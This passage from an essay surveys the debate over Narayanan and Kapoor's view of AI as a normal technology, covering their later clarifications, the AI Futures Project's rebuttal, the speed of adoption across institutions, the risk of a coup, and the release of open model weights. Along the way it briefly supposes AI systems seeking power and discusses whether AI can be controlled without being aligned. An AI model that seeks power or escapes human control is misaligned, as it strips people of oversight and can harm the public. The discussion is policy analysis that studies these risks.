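They have since clarified the limits of their view. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they say their argument about slow adoption doesn't apply to deliberate misuse, because a criminal can use a new ability without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Safety then depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and they expect a rough transition for poorly defended places such as schools, hospitals and power grids. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement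 breaks the pattern. By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, were starting a research organisation whose subjects include the prospects of such self-improvement. They still expect AI's effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by its abilities.

The fullest reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that people can rely on controlling AI without aligning it, and that governments can give "speculative" risks a low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero, but further research might also show that such a risk is large. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. They were right to keep watching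 it, even though later measurements ruled out an impact that year.

If no AI seeks power, the dispute about how quickly AI spreads matters most. The evidence differs between institutions. AI took on about a quarter of Anthropic's research within months, which is very fast for such important work. Courts and tax offices will probably take much longer, giving people time to resist gradual disempowerment. Slow adoption there would protect them less against a coup, which might need only one AI company and part of an army. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their reassurance doesn't cover the most dangerous case.

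Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some precautions against ordinary dangers would make a superintelligence harder to control. Others, such as early warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, help in either case. Making powerful models freely available, for example, would prevent a few companies or officials from monopolising them, but it would also put the models beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend doing this cautiously for now, while being ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model's published weights once people have copied them.
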